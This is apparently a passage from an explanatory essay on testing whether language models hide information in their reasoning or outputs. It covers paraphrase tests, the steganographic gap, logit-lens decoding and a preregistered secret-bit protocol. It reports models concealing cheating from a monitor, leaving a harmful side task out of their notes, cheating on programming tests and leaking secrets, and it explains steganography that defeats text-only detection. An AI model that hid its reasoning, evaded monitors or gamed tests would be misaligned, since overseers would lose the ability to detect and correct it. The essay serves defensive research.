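The paraphrases contained some errors. In one of Roger's examples, the model correctly works out a trigonometric value and then starts to double-check it. The paraphraser turned this into "This is wrong." Errors like that should have lowered the score of the copy trained on paraphrases, so they can't explain why it did so well.

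Anthropic later ran the same test on a newer model and described it in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February. The notes looked like ordinary language throughout, but they could still have contained a code. The researchers used 11,000 mathematical transcripts and a newer paraphraser, with instructions that made it copy fewer long passages word for word. They tested the two copies on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

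The copies again had very similar scores. Anthropic concluded that people could probably understand most of the information in the notes that the model uses on mathematical tasks. This conclusion is suitably limited, because the competition has only 30 problems. A code that decided the answer to one problem would change the score by about three points, little more than sampling error could produce. The result also provides little evidence about notes on other subjects. The test used a version of Opus 4.6 from before the end of training, but most of the reinforcement learning was already done, and Anthropic expected any code to develop gradually.

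In April 2026 Anwar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have publicly reported tests meant to rule out encoded reasoning. Anthropic returned to the subject that month in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, in a section with the same title as the one on Opus 4.6.

A model can also omit information from its notes, and paraphrasing the notes can't detect the omission. In another test, Anthropic told models to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its notes 74 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for Opus 4.6.

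### Codes that survive a rewrite

Paraphrase-and-distil works only if the paraphraser removes the code and leaves the reasoning intact. Anwar and colleagues tested this assumption with codes they planted. They trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that covertly showed whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and to decide from a summary whether to grant the loan. In these invented data, nationality completely determined the right decision, but someone who looked only at the finances would still be right about 70 per cent of the time.

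They planted six codes, two each in the formatting, the wording and the meaning of the summaries. A paraphraser then rewrote the summaries under one of two sets of instructions. The milder set was adapted from Roger's, and under the stronger set the paraphraser had to disrupt any possible hidden signal. The table shows how often the model still made the right decision.

| Where the code was | Original summary | Milder paraphrase | Stronger paraphrase |
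|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting: headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting: lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording: choice of terms | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording: sentence structure | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning: added doubts | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning: slant on the facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The milder paraphraser fully removed only one of the six codes. Neither paraphraser did much to remove codes carried by the meaning, because a faithful paraphrase has to preserve the meaning and therefore the code. A base model trained on these paraphrases could learn the same code, and the test would then wrongly indicate that there was no hidden code.

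Stronger paraphrasing has the opposite problem, because it can damage the content. A model that compared the summaries before and after paraphrasing judged that the stronger instructions had damaged 16 per cent of them, against 3 per cent for the milder ones. One rewrite turned a year's expenses into a month's. If a copy trained on such text did worse, the cause might be the missing information rather than the removal of a code.

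The test can also miss a hidden code if the base model fails to learn it from the original notes, because both copies would then do equally well without it. Developers could partly check for this by comparing the copy trained on the original notes with the model that wrote them. If the copy did much worse, it might have missed something that the model that wrote the notes was using.

These results show that paraphrase-and-distil can fail, but not that it failed for Claude. Anwar and colleagues trained their model directly on examples of each code, and they accept that codes which develop by accident may be easier to disrupt. They also accept that mathematical notes probably offer fewer ways than loan summaries to hide something in the meaning, although even the choice of which method to try first could carry a signal. They didn't test the updated paraphraser that Anthropic used on Opus 4.6.

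Neither Roger's test nor the one on Opus 4.6 included a positive control. Anthropic could have planted a code in some of the notes and checked whether the test detected it. If the test detected four out of five planted codes and rarely gave false alarms, a negative result would cut the odds of a similar code about fivefold. Without a known detection rate, it is hard to say how reassuring a negative result is.

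### Who benefits from the notes?

Instead of trying to remove a code, Anwar and colleagues measure the advantage it gives. The suspected *receiver*, which in this case also wrote the notes, and an equally able reader without the code, called the *sentinel*, both attempt the same task with and without the notes. The tester calculates how much each one gains:

I_rec = U_rec(with notes) − U_rec(without notes)

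I_sen = U_sen(with notes) − U_sen(without notes)

U is the best average score that the reader can achieve, such as the percentage of right answers. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between the gains:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose the receiver solves 40 per cent of a set of problems without the notes and 90 per cent with them, while the sentinel goes from 38 to 58 per cent. The gains are 50 and 20 points, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 30/50, or 0.6. This means the sentinel gained 60 per cent less from the notes than the receiver did.

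Subtracting the scores without notes corrects for any difference in ability between the two readers. If the sentinel had gone from 20 to 70 per cent, it would still have finished 20 points behind the receiver, but the gap would be zero because the notes would have helped both equally.

This method needs no reference distribution. It could even expose the greetings that Alice encoded with a one-time pad, because they would help only Bob plan the escape. The gap depends on the usefulness of the hidden information, not its amount, so a single hidden bit that decides the answer can produce a large gap, while pages of irrelevant hidden text may produce none.

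To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues gave the receiver plain notes on school mathematics and other problems, and gave the sentinel a copy with some of the words scrambled by a simple cipher. When the receiver and sentinel were copies of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were scrambled to 1 when all of them were.

They also used reinforcement learning to train models to track a coin using private code words for heads and tails. One model learned two code words, another learned four, including those two, and a third learned none. When the model with none read notes from the model with four, the normalised gap was 0.92. The gap was close to zero when a model read notes from an identical model.

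The number of code words a sentinel lacks isn't enough to predict the gap. In two cases, the sentinel had two fewer code words than the model whose notes it read. The gap was 0.29 when the sentinel had two and the model had four, but 0.70 when the sentinel had none and the model had two.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its notes in cipher while planting a hidden flaw in a program. The readers had to work out from the notes which input would trigger the flaw. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000.

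A tester has to choose the right task, because readers may be able to get some information from the notes but not the rest. In one trial, the cipher scrambled the words but left the numbers alone. The gap was near zero when readers had to solve the mathematical problem, since the numbers were enough, but large when they had to say whether the notes contained a remark about being evaluated.

The gap also excludes signals that anyone can read. In another version of the loan experiment, a model learned to hint at the right decision through the tone of its summaries. An untrained copy understood the hints just as well, and both readers made the right decision about 88 per cent of the time. The model had encoded information, but a monitor of similar ability would not be at a disadvantage in reading it.

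### Finding an equal reader

The sentinel is the method's weak point. A positive gap shows that the notes helped the receiver more than the sentinel, and Anwar and colleagues accept that this may happen simply because the sentinel is less capable. The sentinel should match the receiver in everything except the ability to read the code. Researchers can easily arrange this when they plant the code themselves, but it is much harder with a model such as o3. An earlier version might be unable to read the code but would probably be weaker in other ways, while a copy of the same model could read any code that o3 could. Another company's model might be as good overall but worse at the task in question.

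Even a sentinel built from the same base model can be a poor match. On the six planted loan codes, the receiver was always right, and its lead over the sentinel ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points. The lead was largest for the code in the headings, where the summaries were longer and more hesitant than the ones the sentinel had learned from, and the sentinel kept approving loans regardless of the finances. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 per cent, so about a third of the original gap came from the unfamiliar style rather than the code.

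The two loan experiments also had different results for similar signals. The untrained model had no trouble with hints in the tone, but a sentinel trained to judge ordinary summaries trailed by 28 points when the code was in the slant on the facts. Although the signals weren't identical, the sentinels' training probably explains part of the difference.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better sentinel. GPT-5 recovered less from GPT-4.1's enciphered notes than sentinels based on GPT-4.1 did. Anwar and colleagues suggest that related models may share habits that help them decode each other's text, or that stricter safeguards may have limited GPT-5. Subliminal learning is another reason for caution, since a text can affect a copy of its author more than other models even when no one has put a message in it.

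They recommend comparing several sentinels of different abilities. If the gap remains even with very capable ones, a code becomes a more likely explanation. Giving a sentinel more time can also help. In the coin experiment, sentinels that had to reason for longer worked out the code words more often, and the gap shrank.

A receiver could hide a code by deliberately doing badly on the test, which would reduce its apparent gain. It could also store information that becomes useful only after the test. Anwar and colleagues planted or trained in every code they studied, so their method has passed tests where they knew the answer, but it hasn't yet shown what o3's odd words are.

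### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

We can also judge the code explanation by how easily a model could learn a code. In a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS 2026, a machine learning conference, Schulz and colleagues separated three abilities: hiding a message the model has been given, reasoning openly in a format that people can't read, and reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. The last requires the model to disguise each intermediate result and then read it back to work out the next one.

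The hidden task was usually to keep a running total or follow a ball under shuffled cups, with each intermediate result encoded in the formatting of an ordinary answer. A separate model rated how suspicious the answers looked. When the researchers explained a code and gave examples, several of eight leading models could hide values accurately without looking suspicious, but essentially none could do the same with values they had to work out along the way.

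The models encoded the first few results correctly but did no better than chance on the later ones. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the early steps internally and wrote down the results, but never used the hidden text to continue the calculation.

Reinforcement learning gave similar results on a five-step task. A model with 35 billion parameters learned to reason in an unreadable format almost at once, and to hide messages within about a hundred training steps. After 760 training steps on hidden reasoning, it encoded only 69 per cent of the results correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Training directly on correct examples worked better, but when it succeeded, hidden reasoning still took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps to learn as hiding messages. Several models never learned some of the tasks.

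The exception was a puzzle about packing items into a bag with a weight limit. The model tries several combinations and reports the best, so it can vary many of them without affecting its answer. GPT-5.5 used these choices to carry out a hidden 24-step calculation and got the right result 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when it had to answer without reasoning. None of the other eight models managed this from instructions and examples. With reinforcement learning, the 35-billion-parameter model learned to do a nine-step version perfectly in about twenty training steps.

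In that run, the researchers rewarded every correctly encoded result. When they rewarded only the final answer, as ordinary training is more likely to do, the same model stayed at chance. A model with 397 billion parameters succeeded within 30 steps and began using the code they had described, although they never rewarded it for using it. Larger models may therefore pick up hidden reasoning more easily, at least when the visible task leaves them enough free choices.

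These experiments are somewhat reassuring about reasoning hidden in ordinary prose, but much less so about o3's odd words, which aren't disguised. If those words are a code, they resemble the openly unreadable reasoning that the models learned quickly. Schulz and colleagues supplied the unreadable format in their main experiments, but a model also quickly learned a format it had designed itself. The difficulty of hiding a calculation is therefore no reason to dismiss the possibility that "marinade" means something.

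### Decoding from inside the model

A model that writes in code may still represent the plain meaning internally. Fang and Marks tested this by training an open model with 70 billion parameters to write its notes in a simple letter-substitution cipher and its answers in normal English. They asked it 50 two-step reasoning questions, such as which city is the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model usually identified the right person and state in its enciphered notes.

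A language model passes text through a stack of layers and converts the last layer's activity into a prediction of the next token. A technique called the *logit lens* applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which shows the word the model seems to rank highest at that stage. Partway through the stack, that word was often the English translation of the word the model was about to write in cipher, with the best match around layer 58.

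Fang and Marks collected these words, removed repeats, and asked a small model to turn them into readable paragraphs. A larger model then compared the paragraphs with the true, deciphered notes. The method recovered much of the original reasoning, and worked better when they kept only the words that the logit lens identified with high confidence.

They call the decoding unsupervised because it doesn't use the cipher's key. But they knew layer 58 was a good choice because they could compare its words with the correct translation. Layer 40 gave much worse results, and someone studying an unknown code would have no translation to help them decide which layer to trust.

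The cipher was also an easy case. It replaced English letter by letter, and the researchers had taught it to a model that already reasoned in English, so the English may still have been present beneath the cipher. Fang and Marks point out that a code emerging from reinforcement learning might be more complicated and might not correspond to English words at all.

Turning scattered words into fluent paragraphs also raises the same problem as Gallup's cipher, because a capable writer can make sense out of very little. In this experiment, the true notes kept the small model from inventing content. With an unknown code, researchers would have to test the decoding by its consequences. If they decode a string of odd words as "California", for example, replacing it with the model's own code for "Texas" should change the model's answer from Sacramento to Austin.

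## What the cases share, where they differ, and a test procedure for model outputs

The table lists ten standards for deciding whether a model's outputs carry hidden information, with a case that shows why each one matters.

| Standard | Case | What it requires for model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | The Genesis permutation test | Assign secrets at random, and shuffle them only in ways the random draw could have produced |
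| Prespecification | The rabbis' names and date forms | Write down the prompts, model version, decoder and threshold before scoring |
| Control text | The "code" in *War and Peace* | Run the same method on outputs from a model that had no secret |
| A limit on the decoder's freedom | Bacon ciphers in Shakespeare | Freeze the decoder, then try it on outputs that nobody used to build it |
| A realistic null hypothesis | The Voynich manuscript | Compare outputs that differ only in the secret, not model text with random text |
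| Blind validation, with "none of these" allowed | Cusum charts and the Book of Mormon | Measure error rates on outputs whose labels the analyst can't see |
| Attention to base rates | The eBay picture search | Check flagged outputs with another test that makes different mistakes |
| Positive control | Paraphrase tests of model reasoning | Plant a weak code and see whether the whole procedure finds it |
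| Evidence of a reader | Subliminal learning | Check whether the outputs change what some receiver does |
| Adversarial replication | The Gans committee | Have both sides approve the rules and the data before anyone scores them |

Most of the failed claims had one of two faults. In some, the researcher had more freedom than the calculation allowed for, as Gallup did when she classified doubtful letters. In others, the calculation left out a plausible explanation, such as an author who was not on the list of suspects.

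Research on AI can have the same faults. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which became famous as evidence of language. But nobody had estimated how often an ape that signs all day would produce an apt pair by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Similarly, to judge a strange passage from a model's reasoning, a reader needs to know how many passages the researcher looked through to find it.

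### How testing a model differs from testing Genesis

Hidden codes in Genesis were very improbable even before any test, because the author would have had to know the future. Hidden messages in model text are much more plausible, since researchers have trained models to write them. As with the eBay pictures, if a test detects 90 per cent of real codes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of texts without one, a positive result multiplies the odds of a code by 90. That raises a prior probability of one in a million to about one in 11,000, and a prior probability of one in 20 to about 83 per cent.

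Models can learn to hide messages, but this doesn't show that a particular model does. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do, and point out that a model that misbehaves on request may just be following instructions.

Genesis is also a fixed text, while a tester can ask a model for thousands of new outputs and decide at random which secret each one might contain. This allows much better experiments, but it also makes it easy to rerun one in private until it succeeds. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests a remedy in its title. If researchers publish their analysis plan before a model exists, they can't have tried the plan on that model first.

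New outputs may come from a slightly different system than the old ones. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports a preregistered study in which language models were unreliable observers when researchers accessed them through shared online services. A tester should therefore collect the outputs for different secrets at the same time, so that a change in the service affects them equally.

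Unlike the text of Genesis, a model may adapt to the test. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models were good at distinguishing transcripts of evaluations from ordinary conversations, but caution that this doesn't show a model recognises its own situation. Training can also teach a model to evade a monitor. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues rewarded models partly on whether a monitor found cheating in their reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. Test prompts should therefore look like ordinary requests, and developers should keep the results out of training.

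Finally, missing a real channel may cost more than a false alarm. One possible response is to count any suggestive data as evidence of dangerous behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues object that letting the stakes influence how people assess evidence can lead to groupthink. It makes more sense to take the stakes into account when deciding what to do. If P is the probability that a channel exists, and a precaution would reliably block it, the precaution is worthwhile when

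P / (1 − P) > (cost of a needless precaution) / (cost of a missed channel)

If missing a channel would do 100 times as much harm as taking a needless precaution, a developer should act once P exceeds about 1 per cent, even though no one has yet shown that the channel exists. Applying the precaution to every output may also be better. Dimgba and Williams found that rewriting every answer blocked 103 of 104 messages hidden in synonyms, while rewriting only the answers flagged by a detector set for few false alarms blocked one.

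### A test with one secret bit

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model that summarises documents for customers reveals anything from its private instructions. The company can test this by using a single bit, a 0 or a 1, as the secret.

1. The tester writes 1,300 ordinary requests and sends each one twice, in separate sessions. The private instructions contain a 0 in one session and a 1 in the other, and tell the model not to reveal it. A coin toss decides which session gets which.
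2. The tester sets aside both answers to 650 of the requests for scoring, and uses the rest for exploration. Each half has 1,300 outputs. Keeping the two answers to a request together prevents a decoder from succeeding by recognising requests it has already seen.
3. The tester searches the exploration half for anything that predicts the bit. There are no restrictions at this stage, so the tester can train classifiers, count punctuation marks or read first letters.
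4. The tester chooses a decoder, a program that reads one output and guesses its bit, and gives an outsider a copy so that nobody can change it later.
5. The decoder guesses the bits in the scoring half, and the tester counts the correct guesses.
6. For each request in the scoring half, a computer tosses a coin and swaps the two bits if it comes up heads. It then counts the correct guesses again, and repeats this many times.

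The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

B is the number of shuffles, and b is the number in which the decoder gets at least as many bits right as it did without shuffling. Suppose the decoder gets 712 of the 1,300 bits right, or 54.8 per cent, and does at least as well in only 3 of 9,999 shuffles. Then p is 4/10,000, or 0.0004.

The 1s in the formula count the real assignment as one of the possibilities. Without them, p would be zero whenever no shuffle did as well as the real bits. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) show that if researchers run 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes that have no effect, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero. The Bonferroni correction can't remove these false positives, because zero multiplied by 30,000 is still zero.

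The shuffles in step 6 repeat the coin tosses from step 1, so exchangeability holds by design, as it does for watermarks with random keys.

For a fair comparison, the two versions of each request must differ only in the bit. One of Vaid's experiments shows how easily another difference can go unnoticed. AI agents working alone on programming problems cheated 7 per cent of the time, but 33 per cent of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The gap appears to have come from a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave lone agents that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents did.

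### How many outputs the test needs

Suppose the tester wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting a decoder that is right 55 per cent of the time, using a one-sided test at the 0.01 level. Under a normal distribution, these requirements correspond to 1.282 and 2.326 standard deviations, so the number of scored outputs is

n = [2.326 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 1.282 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,300

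The next table gives the number for other accuracies. The last column is for a tester who tries 20 decoders on the scoring half.

| Decoder's accuracy | Bits per output | Scored outputs, one decoder | Scored outputs, 20 decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.001 | 8,100 | 13,100 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 320 | 520 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 47 | 77 |

The second column comes from a formula of Shannon's. If every guess has the same probability a of being right, each output carries

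1 + a · log₂ a + (1 − a) · log₂ (1 − a)

bits. At 55 per cent accuracy this is about 0.007, so it would take at least 140 or so outputs to pass on one bit reliably. But a model that writes a million answers a day could still leak about 7,000 bits.

A channel with the same accuracy can carry more information if some guesses are more reliable than others. Suppose the model reveals the bit clearly in one output out of ten and gives no sign of it in the rest. The decoder is right every time on the clear outputs and half the time on the others, which again averages 55 per cent. But a receiver who can tell which outputs are clear gets an average of 0.1 bits per output, about 14 times as much as if every guess were equally reliable. To check for this, the tester can have the decoder rate its confidence in each guess, and decide beforehand to score the most confident tenth separately.

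The 90 per cent figure assumes that the tester has already found a decoder with 55 per cent accuracy, which may be harder than testing it. If the tester tries 1,000 useless features on 1,300 exploratory outputs, the best of them will reach about 54.5 per cent accuracy by chance. A real feature with 55 per cent accuracy would beat them all only about 60 per cent of the time. With 5,200 exploratory outputs, the best useless feature would reach only about 52.2 per cent, and the real one would nearly always beat it. A wide search may therefore need far more outputs for exploration than for scoring.

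### Twenty decoders and a planted code

If the tester tries 20 decoders on the scoring half, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each one from 0.01 to 0.01/20 = 0.0005. The example p-value of 0.0004 would still pass. The tester also needs at least 1,999 shuffles, because with fewer, even a perfect decoder can't reach 0.0005.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the decoders are similar. The tester can instead score all 20 decoders on every shuffle and record the best score each time. Then b is the number of shuffles whose best score is at least as high as the best score on the real bits. This corrects for the 20 attempts while accounting for how much the decoders overlap.

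For a positive control, an outsider can edit a copy of the outputs so that 55 per cent of those with a 1 and 45 per cent of those with a 0 begin with "The". A decoder that uses the first word will then be right 55 per cent of the time. The outsider must plant the code before the exploration starts, without telling the tester what it is, so that the control tests the search for a decoder as well as the final score.

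One planted code is not enough to estimate a detection rate. The outsider should prepare perhaps 20 copies with different codes, some in the formatting, some in the wording and some in the meaning. A few more copies should have no planted code, with the bits reassigned at random, so that the tester can't assume every copy contains one.

### What a negative result rules out

Suppose the frozen decoder gets 655 of 1,300 bits right, or 50.4 per cent, which is not significant. The upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its accuracy is

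0.504 + 1.645 × √(0.25 / 1,300) ≈ 0.527

So the tester can report with 95 per cent confidence that the decoder's accuracy on requests like these is below 52.7 per cent. If all its guesses are equally reliable, that limit allows about 0.002 bits of hidden information per output. If some outputs are much clearer than others, it could allow as much as 0.05 bits. Even the lower figure adds up to 2,000 bits over a million outputs, enough for a message of about 250 characters.

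These limits apply only to that decoder, and another might recover much more from the same text. The planted codes support a broader conclusion. If the tester found 18 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 90 per cent, and a negative result cuts the odds that the text contains a similar code to about a tenth. But with only 20 planted codes, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68 per cent, in which case a negative result would cut the odds to only about a third.

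### Leaks that nobody intended

A positive result shows that the outputs depend on the secret, but not that the model was sending a message. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories written with different secrets and chose the one that matched a given word. The secret word never appeared in any story, but the second model chose correctly up to 79 per cent of the time. For example, a model with the secret "violin" wrote about a stringed instrument with a bow.

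For short jokes, the guesses were close to chance, at 46 to 55 per cent. Several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was, so their jokes gave no clue to it. The near-chance result served as a check that the method doesn't find leaks everywhere.

When Holtzman and West told models to avoid anything associated with the secret, accuracy usually fell below 50 per cent. One model with the secret "patience" wrote about a man hurling a plate and speeding off in his car, so the guesser chose the other story. With GPT-5.4, only 8.8 per cent of the guesses were right, so reversing them would have given 91 per cent accuracy. A one-sided test for accuracy above 50 per cent would have missed this. In the test with a secret bit, the tester can learn the direction from the exploration half. A tester who uses an untrained guesser should run a two-sided test, which raises the number of scored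 outputs from 1,300 to about 1,500.

Holtzman and West's significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because they treat 420 trials per model as independent. The trials use only 15 secret words, paired in 105 ways and with each pair tested in four ways, so the same stories seem to recur in many trials. A score of 79 per cent would be hard to explain by chance even with 15 stories, but GPT-5.4's 42 per cent on the original instruction might be luck. Shuffling the words among the stories would have avoided the problem.

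Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, used a design closer to the one described here. They gave models random numbers to protect, trained a decoder for each model and tested it on numbers it had not seen. Their decoders recovered 82 per cent of four-digit numbers from one model's ordinary answers, although the model refused direct requests for them. They reported the best result from many combinations of prompts and decoders, which would exaggerate a score close to chance. But a random guess would be right one time in 10,000, so luck can't explain 82 per cent.

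They suggest that models leak a number by avoiding it when they write other numbers. This would be an unintended side effect of trying to follow the instruction to protect it, so a reader could learn about the number even though no one meant to send a message.

The tester can distinguish a message from a leak by varying whether the model is told that anyone will receive it. In a random half of the sessions, the instructions would mention another model that will read the answer and needs the bit, and in the rest they would say that nobody else will read it. If the decoder does better only when a receiver is mentioned, its success is much less likely to be a side effect of protecting the number. Summerfield and colleagues praise an Anthropic experiment for a similar control, which changed only whether a supposed user was on the free or paid tier. The comparison takes more data, about 2,600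 scored outputs of each kind to distinguish 55 per cent accuracy with a receiver from 50 per cent without one at the same significance level and power.

### Preregistration in AI research

Vaid's 2026 study shows that researchers can prespecify experiments on AI in considerable detail. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents and mostly tested whether agents copy a teammate who cheats on a programming problem. Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons, analysis code and expected range of each result. Vaid chose the sample sizes by simulating the tests' statistical power, and dated and explained any later changes to a protocol.

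Vaid compared agents working on the same problem, much as the secret-bit test compares answers to the same request, and corrected for the number of comparisons in each experiment. A program flagged possible cheating. Other models then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest, without being told which condition each came from. This check mattered because 22 per cent of the program's flags in the first experiment were wrong. After Vaid revised the program, below 1 per cent were wrong in the next six experiments.

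Vaid planned the pooled analysis of all the experiments only after they were finished, but acknowledges this in the paper and treats the separate preregistered tests as the main evidence. Vaid kept the protocols in the project's own files, however, and intends to release them with the published article. Depositing them in a public registry beforehand would have let outsiders check the dates immediately.

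In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that preregistration should become standard practice. The paper lists researcher degrees of freedom specific to these experiments and offers a template for fixing them in advance while leaving room for exploration. Summerfield and colleagues also recommend preregistration and collaboration between opponents, but they accept that models improve so quickly that a study with every possible control might come out too late to be useful.

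### Schemes that the test would miss

The secret-bit test can still find a scheme nobody thought of in advance, because it prespecifies only the scoring. The tester can look for anything in the exploration half and, if a new idea comes up after the scoring, can collect new outputs and start again.

The objection is stronger for schemes that don't show up in the exploration half at all. A model might reveal the bit only when a request mentions a particular company, or its code might be too complicated to learn from a few thousand examples. The model might also encode a different fact, such as whether it has found a mistake in its instructions. The tester can reduce these gaps by using more varied requests and secrets, but can't eliminate them.

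Perfectly secure steganography defeats any test that looks only at the text. Cachin's version with the one-time pad worked only where the innocent text was itself random. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, extended the idea to any kind of text whose probabilities the sender knows exactly. Suppose innocent letters open with "Dear" 70 per cent of the time and "Hello" 30 per cent. Alice encrypts her message so that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then chooses her greeting with these joint probabilities:

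| | "Dear" | "Hello" |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted bit is 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Encrypted bit is 1 | 20% | 30% |

If the bit is 0, Alice always writes "Dear". If it is 1, she writes "Dear" two times in five and "Hello" three times in five. Since 0 and 1 are equally likely, she writes "Dear" 70 per cent of the time and "Hello" 30 per cent, which are exactly the right frequencies. When Bob reads "Hello", he knows that the bit is 1. When he reads "Dear", the odds are 5 to 2 that it is 0, and Alice can use later words to show which it is.

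If a model encrypted its secret bit and hid it this way, every decoder without the key would be right half the time, no matter how many outputs the tester collected. A decoder's failure to beat chance is therefore no evidence against this kind of scheme.

Using such a scheme would be difficult for a model because it would need to know the exact probabilities of its own words and share a key with the receiver. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the 2022 method also makes some decoding errors and is too slow to be practical with a language model's full vocabulary. But later methods may be faster, and a model that can run programs would not have to do the calculations itself.

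The tester can look for the key or for the receiver. Two copies of the same model might derive the same key from their shared weights, so the tester should use a copy of the suspected model as one of the decoders. Measuring the steganographic gap could also reveal the channel, but Anwar and colleagues explain that this works only if the tester can intercept the text, replay it to different readers and observe their responses safely.

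### A replication that a developer and an evaluator could both accept

If an outside evaluator claims that a developer's model leaks its secret bit and the developer disagrees, each could dismiss a test run by the other. The evaluator might suspect the developer of filtering the outputs or substituting another model, and the developer might suspect the evaluator of trying many decoders and reporting only one.

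The developer and the evaluator could divide the work with a third party they both trust. The developer would commit to a single model version. The third party would draw the bits, send the requests through ordinary customer accounts and plant codes in some copies of the outputs. The evaluator would receive the bits for the exploration half first, and those for the scoring half only after the decoder was frozen.

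The Gans committee's experience suggests putting every instruction in writing and trying the procedure on about 50 requests that won't count. Both sides should then approve the scoring half without seeing the bits. Either side could ask the third party to remove a faulty request and both its answers, up to an agreed limit.

They would also need to agree on what each outcome means. Furstenberg recalled that it was relatively easy to make a positive result credible but much harder to make a negative one decisive. Planted codes make it easier to get a decisive negative result.

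| Planted codes | The model's own outputs | Agreed interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly found | Significant | The outputs reveal the bit. The third party repeats the test once with new requests, then both sides look for the cause. |
| Mostly found | Not significant | A leak as strong as the planted ones is unlikely, at least for codes of those kinds. |
| Mostly missed | Significant | The outputs probably reveal the bit, since a weak test doesn't produce more false positives. Both sides check the procedure for faults. |
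| Mostly missed | Not significant | The test says very little, and the developer can't cite it as reassurance. |

Before the scoring, each side should also write down how likely it thinks a leak is. Suppose the evaluator says 40 per cent and the developer says 2 per cent, and the planted codes show that the test detects 90 per cent of leaks at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A negative result should then lower the evaluator's estimate to about 6 per cent, while a positive result should raise the developer's to about 65 per cent. If either side says it wouldn't change its estimate that much, the two should settle their disagreement about the test before running it.
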